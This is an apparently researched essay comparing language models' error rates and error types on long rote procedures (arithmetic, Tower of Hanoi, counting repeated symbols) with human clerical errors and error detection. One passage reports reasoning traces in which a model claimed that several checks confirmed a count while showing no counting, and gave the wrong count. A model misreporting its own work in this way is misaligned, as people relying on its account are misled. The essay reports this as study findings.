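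The fall in accuracy from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95 steps is far smaller than the baseline formula predicts for accumulating errors. If a model completes 5 steps 63% of the time, its implied error rate per step is 1 − 0.63^(1/5), or 8.8%. A procedure of 95 steps is 19 times as long, so accuracy should be 0.63^19, or about 0.015%. The actual figure is about 1,300 times higher. Accuracy of 20% at 95 steps implies an error rate of only 1.7% per step, about a fifth of the rate implied by the 5-step result.

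The most likely explanation is that the average combines very different models and problems. Suppose half of the attempts have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 20%. With 5 steps, the first half succeed 95% of the time and the second half 33%, for an average of 64%. With 95 steps, they succeed 38% and almost 0% of the time, for an average of 19%. The averages from these invented rates are close to the published figures, even though neither rate changes with length. Attempts with the higher error rate mostly fail early, so the average at 95 steps depends almost entirely on the others.

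Accuracy over all lengths ranged from 1.5% for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024, to 60% for gpt-oss-120b. Models did about 35 percentage points better on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, no doubt partly because repeated multiplication produces enormous numbers, with some answers above 10^190. Accuracy fell by about 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the latest value.

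Some steps also had no effect on the answer. In one published example, the fourth of five steps calculates a value that the fifth doesn't use, so a model could get the fourth step wrong and still return the right answer. Counting every step therefore overestimates how many chances a model has to get the answer wrong.

Other failures had little to do with arithmetic. The share of replies with an answer in the required format fell by about 25 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the models both to show every step and to output only the final answer. A model that followed the second instruction would have had to work without writing anything down, as in the test by Hou and colleagues. gpt-oss-120b often answered without writing out the steps.

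The 8.8% is therefore not comparable to a clerk's error rate. Results for one model on one kind of problem would make a better comparison, and tests using the Tower of Hanoi come closer to providing them.

### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. A simple method generates every move, so solving the puzzle is a rote procedure for anyone who knows it.

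Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models puzzles with 2 to 12 disks. The instructions contained the rules but not the method, so some failures could be errors of planning. That seems unlikely for a model that almost always solves six disks, because the method stays the same as the stack grows. If the accuracy *A* is the share of solutions with every move correct, the implied error rate per move is

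*e* = 1 − *A*^(1/(2^*n* − 1)).

| Disks | Moves | Claude Sonnet 4.5: accuracy | Error per move | o4-mini: accuracy | Error per move | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy | Error per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 96% | 0.06% | 95% | 0.08% | 80% | 0.35% |
| 7 | 127 | 82% | 0.16% | 83% | 0.15% | 52% | 0.51% |
| 8 | 255 | 55% | 0.23% | 61% | 0.19% | 22% | 0.59% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 16% | 0.18% | 22% | 0.15% | 3% | 0.34% |
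| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0.10% | 4% | 0.08% | 0% | – |

These three models date from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy falls from 82% with 7 disks to 16% with 10. An error rate of about 0.2% per move is enough to produce a drop this steep. Clerks who copied forms made errors at a similar rate per field.

The conversion depends on how Igbinedion and colleagues scored the solutions. They set 30 problems for each number of disks, but some of their accuracies, such as 99% and 2%, cannot come from marking 30 answers right or wrong. If partly correct solutions earned some credit, the share of perfect solutions was lower than the reported accuracy, and the true error rates per move are higher than those in the table.

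Some models also failed by not writing out the full answer. Igbinedion and colleagues used other models to search the reasoning for statements that it would be too long to write, although there was enough room. Such statements accompanied 73% of failures by Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% by DeepSeek R1, so converting these two models' accuracy to an error rate per move would count refusals as wrong moves. The shares for the three models in the table were 11%, 20% and 5%, so most of their failures were genuine attempts.

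### When errors are not independent

The implied error rates rise up to 8 disks and then fall, whereas they would stay constant if each move carried the same independent risk. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also report in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that the formula for independent errors fits their data badly. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts covering eight repetitive tasks, including reversing a list, adding long numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi with the method supplied.

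They propose that the errors come from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text when producing the next one. If attention is always slightly off, the deviations add up over a long text, and the model produces a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula is equivalent to saying that accuracy on a task of length *c* is the probability that

*Z*₁² + *Z*₂² + … + *Z*_*q*² < *q*/(*rc*²),

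where each *Z* is an independent draw from a standard bell curve, *r* is a noise rate, and *q* is the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. Doubling the length cuts the right-hand side to a quarter. Accuracy stays near 100% on short tasks, drops steeply, and then tails off more slowly than it would with independent errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results provide a rough comparison, although Raju and Netrapalli did not test that model. If errors were independent, its accuracy of 82% at 7 disks would fall to 67% at 8 disks, 20% at 10 and 0.2% at 12. Raju and Netrapalli's formula with *q* = 1 predicts 50%, 13% and 3%. The reported accuracies were 55%, 16% and 2%, which are closer to the formula's predictions.

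This doesn't establish the mechanism. A mixture of easier and harder attempts could produce a similar tail, as it did for the arithmetic procedures. Raju and Netrapalli found that a version in which the deviations accumulate more slowly fits about as well. Their formula also fails completely on one task. Still, they give a reason to doubt that a steep drop in accuracy at some length means a model's reasoning has collapsed.

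Errors can also cluster on particular steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave the model the best strategy for two puzzles. In one condition, they asked for each move separately and showed the model only the current position. This generally worked better than having it write the whole solution at once. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's chance of error was at most 8% on any move. This is an upper limit for the worst move, so it is consistent with the much lower averages in the table.

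The other puzzle, Checkers Jumping, requires swapping two blocks of *n* coloured pieces along a row in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Models made almost no errors on most moves, but on larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. The difficult moves mostly varied between models, so the puzzle itself does not fully explain why they were difficult.

Such moves make an average error rate misleading. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes 195 moves. A model that always gets one particular move wrong and the rest right has an average error rate of 0.5%. The baseline formula gives it a 37% chance of solving the puzzle, but it will never solve it. Asking again rarely helps, because the model tends to repeat the same wrong move. GPT-5.2 sometimes got a difficult move right when it reached that move partway through a correct sequence, an example of self-conditioning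 helping the model.

### Error rates per step

The baseline formula puts most of these results on a common scale, although the units still differ.

| Task | Model | Result | Error rate | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total, immediate answers | Qwen3-32B | Below 50% by turn 15 | At least 4.5% | Turn |
| Running total in one reply, with thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% at 120 steps | 0.19% | Word |
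| Running total in one reply, with thinking | Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% at 432 steps | 0.05% | Word |
| Running total in one reply, with thinking | GPT-5 | 80% at 2,176 steps | 0.01% | Word |
| Ledger, code and sum | Qwen3-8B | Errors counted directly | 0.77% | Record |
| MD5 | gpt-oss-120b | 20% to 62% at 196 steps | 0.25% to 0.8% | Call |
| Tower of Hanoi | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% at 255 moves | 0.23% | Move |

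The highest and lowest error rates come from the same task and differ by a factor of more than 400. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Qwen3-32B, but it could also write out its working, and the results from Hou and colleagues suggest that this alone can change the error rate substantially. Anyone who quotes a model's error rate on a procedure should therefore say whether the model could write anything down.

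None of these experiments had people do the same task, so any comparison with people has to use an error rate from similar work. For the ledger, the clerks' 0.29% per field is a reasonable choice, though each of the model's records combines a code and a sum, and the clerks had a chance to correct their typing. For the running total, Panko's 1% to 5% for simple calculations may be a closer match. Qwen3-32B answering at once has an error rate near the top of that range, and GPT-5 with thinking has a rate far below the range.

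Two benchmarks from October 2026 cover newer models, but neither gives the model a procedure to follow. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs that simulate events in a three-dimensional world. GPT-6 Astra, and Fable 5.1 running in the coding tool Claude Code, scored about a fifth as high on simulations with 13 stages as on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex, another coding tool. The model has to work out how each stage causes the next, so the decline could come from errors in planning as well as execution.

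*CLASHarness* (2026) tests models that operate a computer while other agents interfere. The share of steps that ended in a tool error ranged from 0.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Tool errors are different from the errors counted in clerical work, though the rates look similar. A click on the wrong button is not a tool error if the click itself works, and a model that sees an error message can try again.

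## Whether models make the same kinds of error as people

A model and a clerk who each get 0.3% of fields wrong may need different supervision. If the clerk swaps neighbouring digits and the model leaves out whole records, a check that catches one kind of error will miss the other. Comparing error rates therefore doesn't show whether a model's errors are "human-like", a term people use in at least three senses.

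Models and people could make the same kind of error in three senses. In the weakest sense, their errors look the same; for example, both skip a step. In a stronger sense, the same conditions make both more likely to skip it. Interruptions make people lose their place, so a model that skipped more steps after an interruption would be more like a person than one that didn't. In the strongest sense, both skip the step for the same reason.

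The same error in a person and a model is poor evidence of a common cause. A clerk might skip step 14 because the telephone rang, and a model might skip it because its software had deleted that part of the instructions, but the two records would be identical. Establishing a common cause takes experiments that vary the conditions or, for a model, change its internal workings. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment on counting.

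### Counting repeated symbols

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Stanford engineers Dai and Fan gave 126 language model variants a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times the letter appeared. The models counted correctly up to some length, then often jumped to numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when the true count was far away. A later version, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), tested 205 models on strings of successive lengths, starting from a single symbol.

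The later version defines a model's *counting capacity* as the length beyond which it gives the exact count less than half the time. The median is 50 symbols and the highest is 627, for Claude Opus 4. Newer models do not always have higher capacities. Claude Opus 4.6's is about 620, but Opus 4.8's is 133 or less.

As the number of items grows, accuracy falls far more suddenly than it would if models occasionally miscounted an item. Under the baseline formula, with a constant error rate *e* per item, accuracy falls to 80% at 0.22/*e* items, 50% (the capacity) at 0.69/*e* and 20% at 1.61/*e*. The fall from 80% to 20% should therefore span twice the capacity, but Dai and Fan found that it typically spans a tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, should fall from 80% at about 100 items to 20% at about 740. In repeated tests, it fell from 80% at 313 items to 20% at 345.

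The wrong answers also form patterns. Some are the same round number whatever the true count, and others are off by a fixed amount. Of the 47 wrong answers Gemini 3.7 Flash gave beyond its capacity, 32 were exactly 100 too low, and the last digit was usually right. The missing hundred remained when Dai and Fan asked the model to write the answer in words or with spaces between the digits, so the error does not come from writing the final number. It could still arise in the reasoning the model writes beforehand.

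### How people lose count

Cordes, Gelman and colleagues (2001), in *Variability Signatures Distinguish Verbal from Nonverbal Counting*, asked adults to press a key a given number of times, up to 32, as fast as they could. Participants counted their presses aloud in some sessions and in others said "the" with each press, which was meant to stop them counting in words.

Someone counting aloud can skip an item or count it twice. Suppose each happens 1% of the time. A skip lowers the total by one and a double count raises it by one, so they partly cancel out. Each item adds about 0.02 to the variance of the total, so the standard deviation after *N* items is about √(0.02*N*). That is 1.4 after 100 items and 2.8 after 400, so the typical error becomes smaller relative to the count.

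The results were consistent with this. On a logarithmic plot of relative error against the target number, skips and double counts should give a slope of −0.5. Participants who counted aloud in full had an average slope of −0.51. When they said "the" instead, the slope was −0.06, so their errors grew in proportion to the target, as they would if people were relying on a rough sense of quantity. Only five people contributed usable data on counting aloud in full, and their average slope was not reliably different from zero. The six who counted repeatedly from one to ten had an average slope of −0.69, which was reliably different from zero.

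With the invented 1% rates, being 100 short in a count of 400 would be an error of about 35 standard deviations, so Gemini's missing hundreds can't be an accumulation of single skips. But a person who repeatedly counts to 100 could lose a whole hundred at once by forgetting how many hundreds had passed. The experiment stopped at 32 presses, so it can't show how often people do this.

People also count badly when they cannot use words. Cordes and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Logie and Baddeley had people count rapid flashes while repeating "the". Beyond six or seven flashes, the participants were right less than half the time. Most models can count much further. But the average size of people's errors grew steadily with the number of flashes, whereas a model tends to be exact until it fails.

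Dai and Fan point out that a person with a pencil has no such limit, because they can tick off each letter. A model can't mark the text it receives, and a note such as "37 so far" doesn't show which of the identical letters it had reached. This may explain why turning on reasoning made no difference to the median capacity in 77 models, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. The same models get much further when the items are distinguishable. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, can count only about 89 letters but kept a running total through 320 updates.

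### Conditions that make counting harder

The choice of symbols greatly affects some models. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity fell from 89 to 19 when section signs replaced the commas between the letters. Nobody has tested people on the same strings, but someone ticking off letters with a pencil would have little reason to count four times as far with commas as with section signs.

Extra memory load makes people more likely to forget steps, so giving models a second task allows a more direct comparison. In their first version, Dai and Fan reported that a reasoning or coding question disrupted GPT-5.4 mini's counting more than irrelevant text of the same length did, and concluded that the two tasks compete for a limited internal resource. The later version supports a narrower claim. Dai and Fan gave two models several kinds of second task and repeated each test five times. Following a chain of references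 lowered Claude Sonnet 5's capacity by a third, but had no such effect on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Applying a rule to a grid lowered Gemini's capacity by about a fifth, but they could not statistically distinguish this drop from the effect of the added text. The other tasks had little effect. Models may therefore share this human weakness to some degree, but the evidence is limited to one task in one model.

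### The same wrong count from different causes

Even two models can make the same error for different reasons. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count the words in lists of 3 to 15 words. Qwen 2.5 32B correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of 11, which it usually counted as 12. Gemma 2 27B also tended to give a nearby even number when the true count was odd. Llama 3.1 70B usually gave too low a count, and OLMo 2 32B favoured a few mid-sized numbers.

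Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe, a simple statistical readout, to estimate the count from the numbers inside a model's last layer, the final stage of its text processing. When a model's answer was wrong, the probe still recovered the true count between 85% and 96% of the time, depending on the model, so the last layer usually contained the correct count even though the model gave a different answer.

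Reversing and halving the output of one component in a late layer corrected about 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen 32B, but only 5.5% in Gemma. If the shared preference for even numbers had come from the same fault, this repair should have worked about equally well in both. The causes may still have something in common, because another intervention could shift the answers of both models. In a wider test on Qwen, the repair corrected 84 answers but spoiled 182 that had been right.

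In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) found a similar failure in five small Llama and Qwen models. Probes could read the correct count of a repeated word at every layer, but a component 85% to 93% of the way through the model replaced it with a fixed wrong answer. Disabling that component changed the answer.

Models seem to fail differently on longer sequences. In the six models that Dai and Fan examined, when the count exceeded a model's capacity, early layers still held a rough indication of it, but no probed layer held the exact number. The errors on short lists resemble human slips, like saying "twelve" when you have counted eleven, and the errors on long sequences resemble lapses, like losing count. Scoring only the final answers cannot distinguish these two kinds of error.

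Ait Hou and colleagues had three models list the items before giving a number, which raised their accuracy on short lists to between 97% and 100%. Pointing at each object in turn also helps people who lose count. But the same remedy can work on different faults, so this does not establish that the models' errors and people's errors have a common cause.

### Skipping, stopping early and repeating

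Many models write out their reasoning as they count, so readers can see where a count appears to go wrong. With help from a language model, Dai and Fan classified 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer or no answer.

| What happens in the written reasoning | Number |
|---|---|
| Recounts until it reaches the token limit | 140 |
| Stops at a round number | 125 |
| Counts past the true end | 96 |
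| Gets the size of the last group wrong | 95 |
| States an answer first, then confirms it | 57 |
| Applies a correct formula to a number it never counted | 56 |
| Never puts the answer in the final reply | 55 |
| Describes a method without carrying it out | 47 |
| Counts an inaccurate copy of the sequence | 26 |

When people skipped ahead in the UNRAVEL experiments, they usually skipped only one step. Models can skip many more. When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy the letters without counting, Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 correctly, then began leaving out blocks, which made its copies 50 to 200 letters short. A clerk who turns two pages at once also leaves out a block, but that block ends at a page break, whereas nothing in the model's text marked off 50 or 100 letters.

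Stopping early resembles the human post-completion error, in which people typically forget a final step after achieving their main goal. Both leave out the end of the procedure, but a model that stops after 100 of 130 letters omits 30 items of the same work it had been doing. Refusing to write out a long Tower of Hanoi solution differs from both because the model states that it is stopping.

Repetition is also more extreme in models. After an interruption, people most often repeat the step they have just done, whereas some models recounted the whole sequence repeatedly, sometimes abandoning a correct count. One counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual string. In the copying test, Claude Sonnet 5 duplicated material, making its copy up to 475 letters too long. Self-conditioning could contribute to these loops, because a text full of recounts is likely to continue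 with another recount.

In 434 of the 697 cases, the answer did not follow from the written reasoning. One model wrote that several checks had confirmed a count of 36, but it showed no counting, and there were 37 letters. Airline pilots do something that looks similar when they respond to a checklist item without looking at the instrument. Even a correct answer may not come from the written reasoning. Another model stopped its written tally at 93 and then gave the correct total, 198, so it must have reached the answer in a way it did not write down.

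### Strong habits and probable outputs

Some slips happen when a habit displaces the action a person intended. Reason argues that this is most likely when the person's attention is elsewhere and the two actions have something in common. Norman describes someone who had recently been playing cards and, while counting photocopied pages, went from 10 to "Jack, Queen, King". The error depends on how well practised the wrong sequence is, and it occurs where the two sequences overlap.

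Language models have a comparable bias towards probable text. When McCoy and colleagues asked models to reverse a list of words, the models did better if the reversed list formed a likely sequence, even though the correct procedure was the same.

Training a model to reason does not necessarily remove this bias. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, on reversing lists, decoding simple ciphers, translating into Pig Latin, and swapping the positions of articles such as "the". Like the five older models in the comparison, o1 was more accurate when the correct output was probable. It also used more tokens when the correct output was improbable.

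The counting results suggest that the bias persists in later models. A version of Qwen 2.5 32B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was about as biased toward even numbers as the ordinary version. In 2026, Dai and Fan found that reasoning models still stopped at round totals. It isn't clear why the models are biased toward these numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues checked how often whole numbers occurred in 50,000 of OLMo's training documents. Accuracy was higher for more frequent numbers overall, but not for lists of eight or more words, where most of the errors occurred.

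Substituting something familiar for something unfamiliar is the human error that models share most convincingly, because the errors look alike and depend on similar conditions. A clerk copying the surname "Thompsen" may type the more familiar "Thompson", and a model may do so for a similar reason. A test could vary how familiar the wrong spelling is and measure whether people and models both make the substitution more often as familiarity increases. The causes could still differ, because Reason's account of the human error depends on inattention, and nobody has established what the equivalent would be in a model.

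### Faulty rules in arithmetic

Children often get subtraction wrong by consistently following a faulty rule, rather than by slipping while carrying out a correct one. Brown and Burton described many such rules in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978). One is to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which avoids borrowing. A pupil who does this works out 352 − 178 as 226 instead of 174. The pupil applies the rule correctly in every column, so a teacher who knows the rule can predict the pupil's next wrong answer.

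Models typically show a different pattern of errors. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), their arithmetic quickly gets worse as the numbers grow, especially in multiplication. A pupil with the faulty subtraction rule would get even 52 − 18 wrong. Accuracy that depends on length suggests unreliable execution, although it doesn't rule out a faulty rule that matters only for long numbers. To identify such a rule, a researcher would have to show that a single wrong procedure reproduces a model's answers to many different problems.

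The pupils apply a wrong rule to the right numbers, and the counting traces contain almost the reverse error. In 56 cases, the model correctly reasoned that the number of letters is one more than the number of commas, but it had never counted the commas and used a wrong number for them.

### Errors on puzzles and logic problems

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared people and models more directly on reasoning problems in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. They extended the search for faulty rules to ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

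LeGris and colleagues started with a short computer program that solves each puzzle. For every wrong answer, they had a language model suggest small edits to the program and kept those that reproduced the wrong answer exactly. For example, if the correct rule is to colour the least common shape red and someone instead coloured the shape furthest to the right, an edit that selects the rightmost shape would reproduce their answer. They tested two models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort. The method accounted for 49% of the human errors they considered and 52% to 63% of the errors in each model configuration.

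The most common error for both people and models was to carry out the right operation using the wrong feature, as in the example. It made up 45% of the human errors that the method could explain, and between 43% and 64% of the models'. Both also tended to use rules that were simpler than the correct one or that fitted only some of the examples.

LeGris and colleagues then trained three classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using the edited programs. They measured success by ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen model error a higher "machine" score than a randomly chosen human error. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation 1. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69 on all the model errors pooled, and 0.68 to 0.77 on errors from the model configurations that were less accurate than people. On errors from the two configurations that were more accurate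 than people, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably above chance.

Some of the differences between human and model errors concern execution. About 12% of human errors involved skipping a single drawing or colouring step, compared with 2% to 9% of model errors. Model errors more often involved adding an unnecessary arithmetic operation. People and models also found different puzzles hard. Success rates on individual puzzles correlated at 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model configurations.

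These results provide little evidence about rote work because the solver has to discover the rule. LeGris and colleagues also filtered the human data to focus on conceptual errors, which removed many of the procedural slips that would matter most here. They caution that an edited program describes the rule behind an answer, not how the person or model arrived at it.

Logic problems provide some evidence that the same conditions affect both people and models. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, ICLR, 2026) tested 38 models on 383 problems, using a theory of human reasoning to predict which fallacies people would commit. In a problem of this kind, a drawer contains either a red pen and a ruler, or a blue pen and a stapler. People tend to conclude that if the drawer contains a red pen, it must also contain a ruler.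 But a drawer with a blue pen and a stapler could also contain a red pen without a ruler.

More capable models were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers were the predicted fallacies, with a modest correlation of 0.36. Reversing the order of the premises reduced the fallacies in many of the models, as it does in people. This is stronger evidence of human-like reasoning than a matching wrong answer, but models could have picked up the pattern from human-written text without reasoning as people do. These problems also differ from rote procedures because the solver has to decide what follows from the premises.

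A model can match people's overall accuracy but differ from them in which problems it gets wrong. In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) had 25 people and eight models complete abstract sequences such as ABCDDCBA. People got 82% right. Llama 3.3 70B also got 82%, but its accuracy across the eight types of pattern correlated at only 0.27 with theirs. Qwen 2.5 72B got 81%, and its accuracy correlated at 0.71. The researchers also compared the models' internal activity with electrical recordings from people's brains. These correlations averaged 0.21 and were not statistically significant, so they provide little evidence that similar patterns of difficulty in people and models have a common cause.

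### Classifying the errors of AI agents

Accident investigators have the same difficulty tracing an error to its cause. In aviation, they use a system called HFACS to examine the conditions that preceded an unsafe act, the supervision and the organisation, as well as the act itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser.

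One proposed framework divides the causes of AI agent incidents into three types. *System factors* come from how developers built the agent, including its training and the software around the model. *Contextual factors* come from the task, such as unclear instructions or a tool that stops responding. *Cognitive errors* are failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, and are the most immediate causes of an incident.

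If an agent following a 20-step procedure omits step 14, the surrounding software might have removed that step from the text available to the model (a system factor), or the tool for the step might have been unavailable (a contextual factor). The model might also have read the step and failed to carry it out. Someone who looks only at the result might call any of these a lapse. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs of the agent's activity and details of its software and tools, so that investigators can test these explanations.

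The framework is useful for generating hypotheses, but borrowing categories from human factors does not show that agents fail as people do. Calling an omission a cognitive error identifies the part of the process that failed, but does not imply that the model was tired or distracted, so remedies for fatigue or distraction might have no effect.

### Whether people would fail too

People often defend a model that fails on a long task by saying that a person would fail too. This argument became prominent after Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* in June 2025. They gave reasoning models increasingly large versions of four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, although they had tokens left. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi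 barely helped. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning and in carrying out exact steps.

The best case for the defence uses the baseline formula. Suppose a careful person gets 0.3% of moves wrong, about the rate at which clerks get fields wrong, and does not check their work. They would solve the puzzle 68% of the time with 7 disks, but only 5% of the time with 10 disks, which take 1,023 moves. Nobody would conclude from this that the person didn't understand the larger puzzle, so the same fall in accuracy can't show that a model is unable to reason. Giving either of them the method probably wouldn't help, because the errors come from carrying it out.

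Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised further objections: some models had stopped because the answer was getting too long, some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and models could write a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi. A person who wrote such a program would have shown they understood the method, even if they could not write out a thousand moves by hand.

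The best argument for Apple's side starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's early failure in the river-crossing puzzle, which the length of the procedure can't explain. The model made no more than about five correct moves there, but up to 100 in the Tower of Hanoi. To have an even chance of failing within five moves, it would need an error rate of 13% per move, far above the rates for people doing simple work. But the river-crossing puzzle requires planning, so this is evidence about reasoning, not rote execution.

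Another objection is that the person in the argument usually has no aids. A person moving real disks can see where they are and can take back a large disk placed on a small one. People in the counting test lose count after a few flashes when they can't use words, but with a pencil they could count as far as they like. The Apple researchers tested no people, so "people would fail too" was a prediction, and its truth depends on whether they may use paper, take their time and check each move.

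Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, accepted that many people would go wrong with eight disks, but replied that we build computers to do reliably what people can't. This is a good reason not to give the model the work, but it doesn't answer the defence, which concerns what a failure reveals about reasoning. A payroll office would be right to reject a model that made as many errors as a tired clerk, but those errors alone wouldn't show that the model didn't understand payroll.

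The argument also assumes that people and models fail in similar ways. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders dispute this in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different From Human Mistakes* (2025). They argue that people's mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of their knowledge and often come with signs such as tiredness or an admission of ignorance, whereas a model can make mistakes anywhere and may state them as confidently as its correct answers. They accept that some model mistakes are human-like, such as giving different answers when a question is reworded.

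Errors that can occur anywhere are not necessarily random. The counting errors were regular enough for Dai and Fan to use them to identify models. They tested eight of the Claude names that a reseller advertised, and the wrong answers matched so closely that all eight names had to lead to the same model, which the operator confirmed. A given model's errors can therefore be predictable and still surprise someone who expects the errors a person would make.

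Schneier and Sanders are most concerned about safeguards. Casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one job for too long, and surgical teams count instruments so that none is left in a patient. Both precautions are based on long experience of how people fail. Rotation would not help with a model that drops a hundred from its count at any hour, and a second count would help only if it did not repeat the error.

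## Noticing and repairing errors over a whole task

A worker who makes an error can still finish the task correctly by noticing and fixing the error in time. The baseline formula allows for this crudely, by assuming that the worker catches a constant share of errors before they do harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in more detail with a three-state model. A run is *clean* while it contains no uncorrected error, *contaminated* while it contains one, and *failed* once the damage is beyond repair. For example, a clerk who enters a wrong balance can correct it until the statement goes to the customer.

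At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability *q*. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability *r*, fails with probability *b*, and otherwise stays contaminated. Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with *q* = 3% and *b* = 5%. The table uses those values and adds a worker who makes half as many errors.

| Chance of repair per step (*r*) | Clean after 100 steps, 3% error rate | Clean after 100 steps, 1.5% error rate |
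|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% |
| 25% | 58% | 75% |
| 50% | 73% | 85% |

For a worker who never repairs errors, halving the error rate raises the chance of a clean finish from 5% to 22%. At the original error rate, a 5% chance of repair at each step raises it slightly more, and a 25% chance raises it to 58%. To reach 58% without repair, the worker would need an error rate of about 0.5%, less than a fifth of the original.

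The share of errors repaired depends only on how fast the worker repairs them relative to how fast they do damage. Given enough time, a contaminated run returns to clean with probability *r*/(*r* + *b*), which replaces the constant share in the baseline formula. With *r* = 25% and *b* = 5%, the worker repairs 83% of errors, and the effective error rate falls from 3% to 0.5% per step. If statements went out five times as fast, the same worker would repair only half.

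In the model, every error is equally easy to notice. In practice, an error that remains after ten steps is probably harder to notice than most, so it is less likely than a new error to be repaired at the next step.

### How well people find errors

Panko gives detection rates for people who checked every word, line or formula.

| Work checked | Share of errors found |
|---|---|
| Spelling errors that do not form a word ("ther" for "there") | 85% to 95% |
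| Spelling errors that form another word ("love" for "live") | About 70% |
| Program code, one inspector | 40% to 60% |
| Program code, a group | 70% to 80% |
| Spreadsheets, one inspector | 50% to 60% |

A reader can spot "ther" without understanding the sentence, but has to follow the meaning to notice that "love" should be "live". Panko roughly estimates that people detect 85% to 99% of typing and pointing errors in spreadsheets, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost no errors in the design of the whole spreadsheet, including omissions. The rate for typing and pointing errors is higher than we might expect, since a mistyped digit usually produces another valid number and so could be as hard to spot as a wrong word.

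Groups outperform individuals mostly on the errors that individuals find hardest to detect. Inspectors find fewer errors when they hurry or work for too long, and Panko recommends stopping after about two hours or 200 lines of code.

These people were looking for errors, whereas someone carrying out a procedure has to notice their own while doing the work. Panko summarises a 1984 study in which Carl Martin Allwood followed students' reasoning as they solved mathematical problems. The students corrected many errors along the way, sometimes because they suspected a particular error and sometimes because they only felt that something was wrong. They also routinely rechecked work that seemed fine, and often found errors they had not suspected. A worker who checks only when something feels wrong will therefore miss some errors.

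In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) asked people to think aloud as they worked on two statistics problems. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors, or 45%, and about half of those were calculation errors. Instructions to check each step after completing it eliminated nine errors. People most often noticed an error because a calculation gave an extreme value. That would help a clerk notice an extra zero, but not a running total that is too low by 3, because the total wouldn't look unusual.

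*Detection of Everyday Errors* classifies the ways people discovered nearly 600 slips and mistakes in a diary study. Diaries can't provide a detection rate because people can't record errors they never notice.

Noticing an error may also affect the next step. In rapid laboratory tasks, people usually respond more slowly just after an error, which psychologists call *post-error slowing*. If they slow down to take more care, their next response should be more accurate, but accuracy improves in some experiments and stays the same or falls in others. One explanation for the failures to improve is that the error distracts people from the next response. Participants in these tasks typically respond every second or two, so the results may not apply to a clerk who finds a wrong entry and has time to think about it.

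### How well agents find their own errors

Wang and colleagues cite evidence from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) that AI agents rarely catch their own mistakes. The study covers 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, operated a computer through a terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path that could still solve the task.

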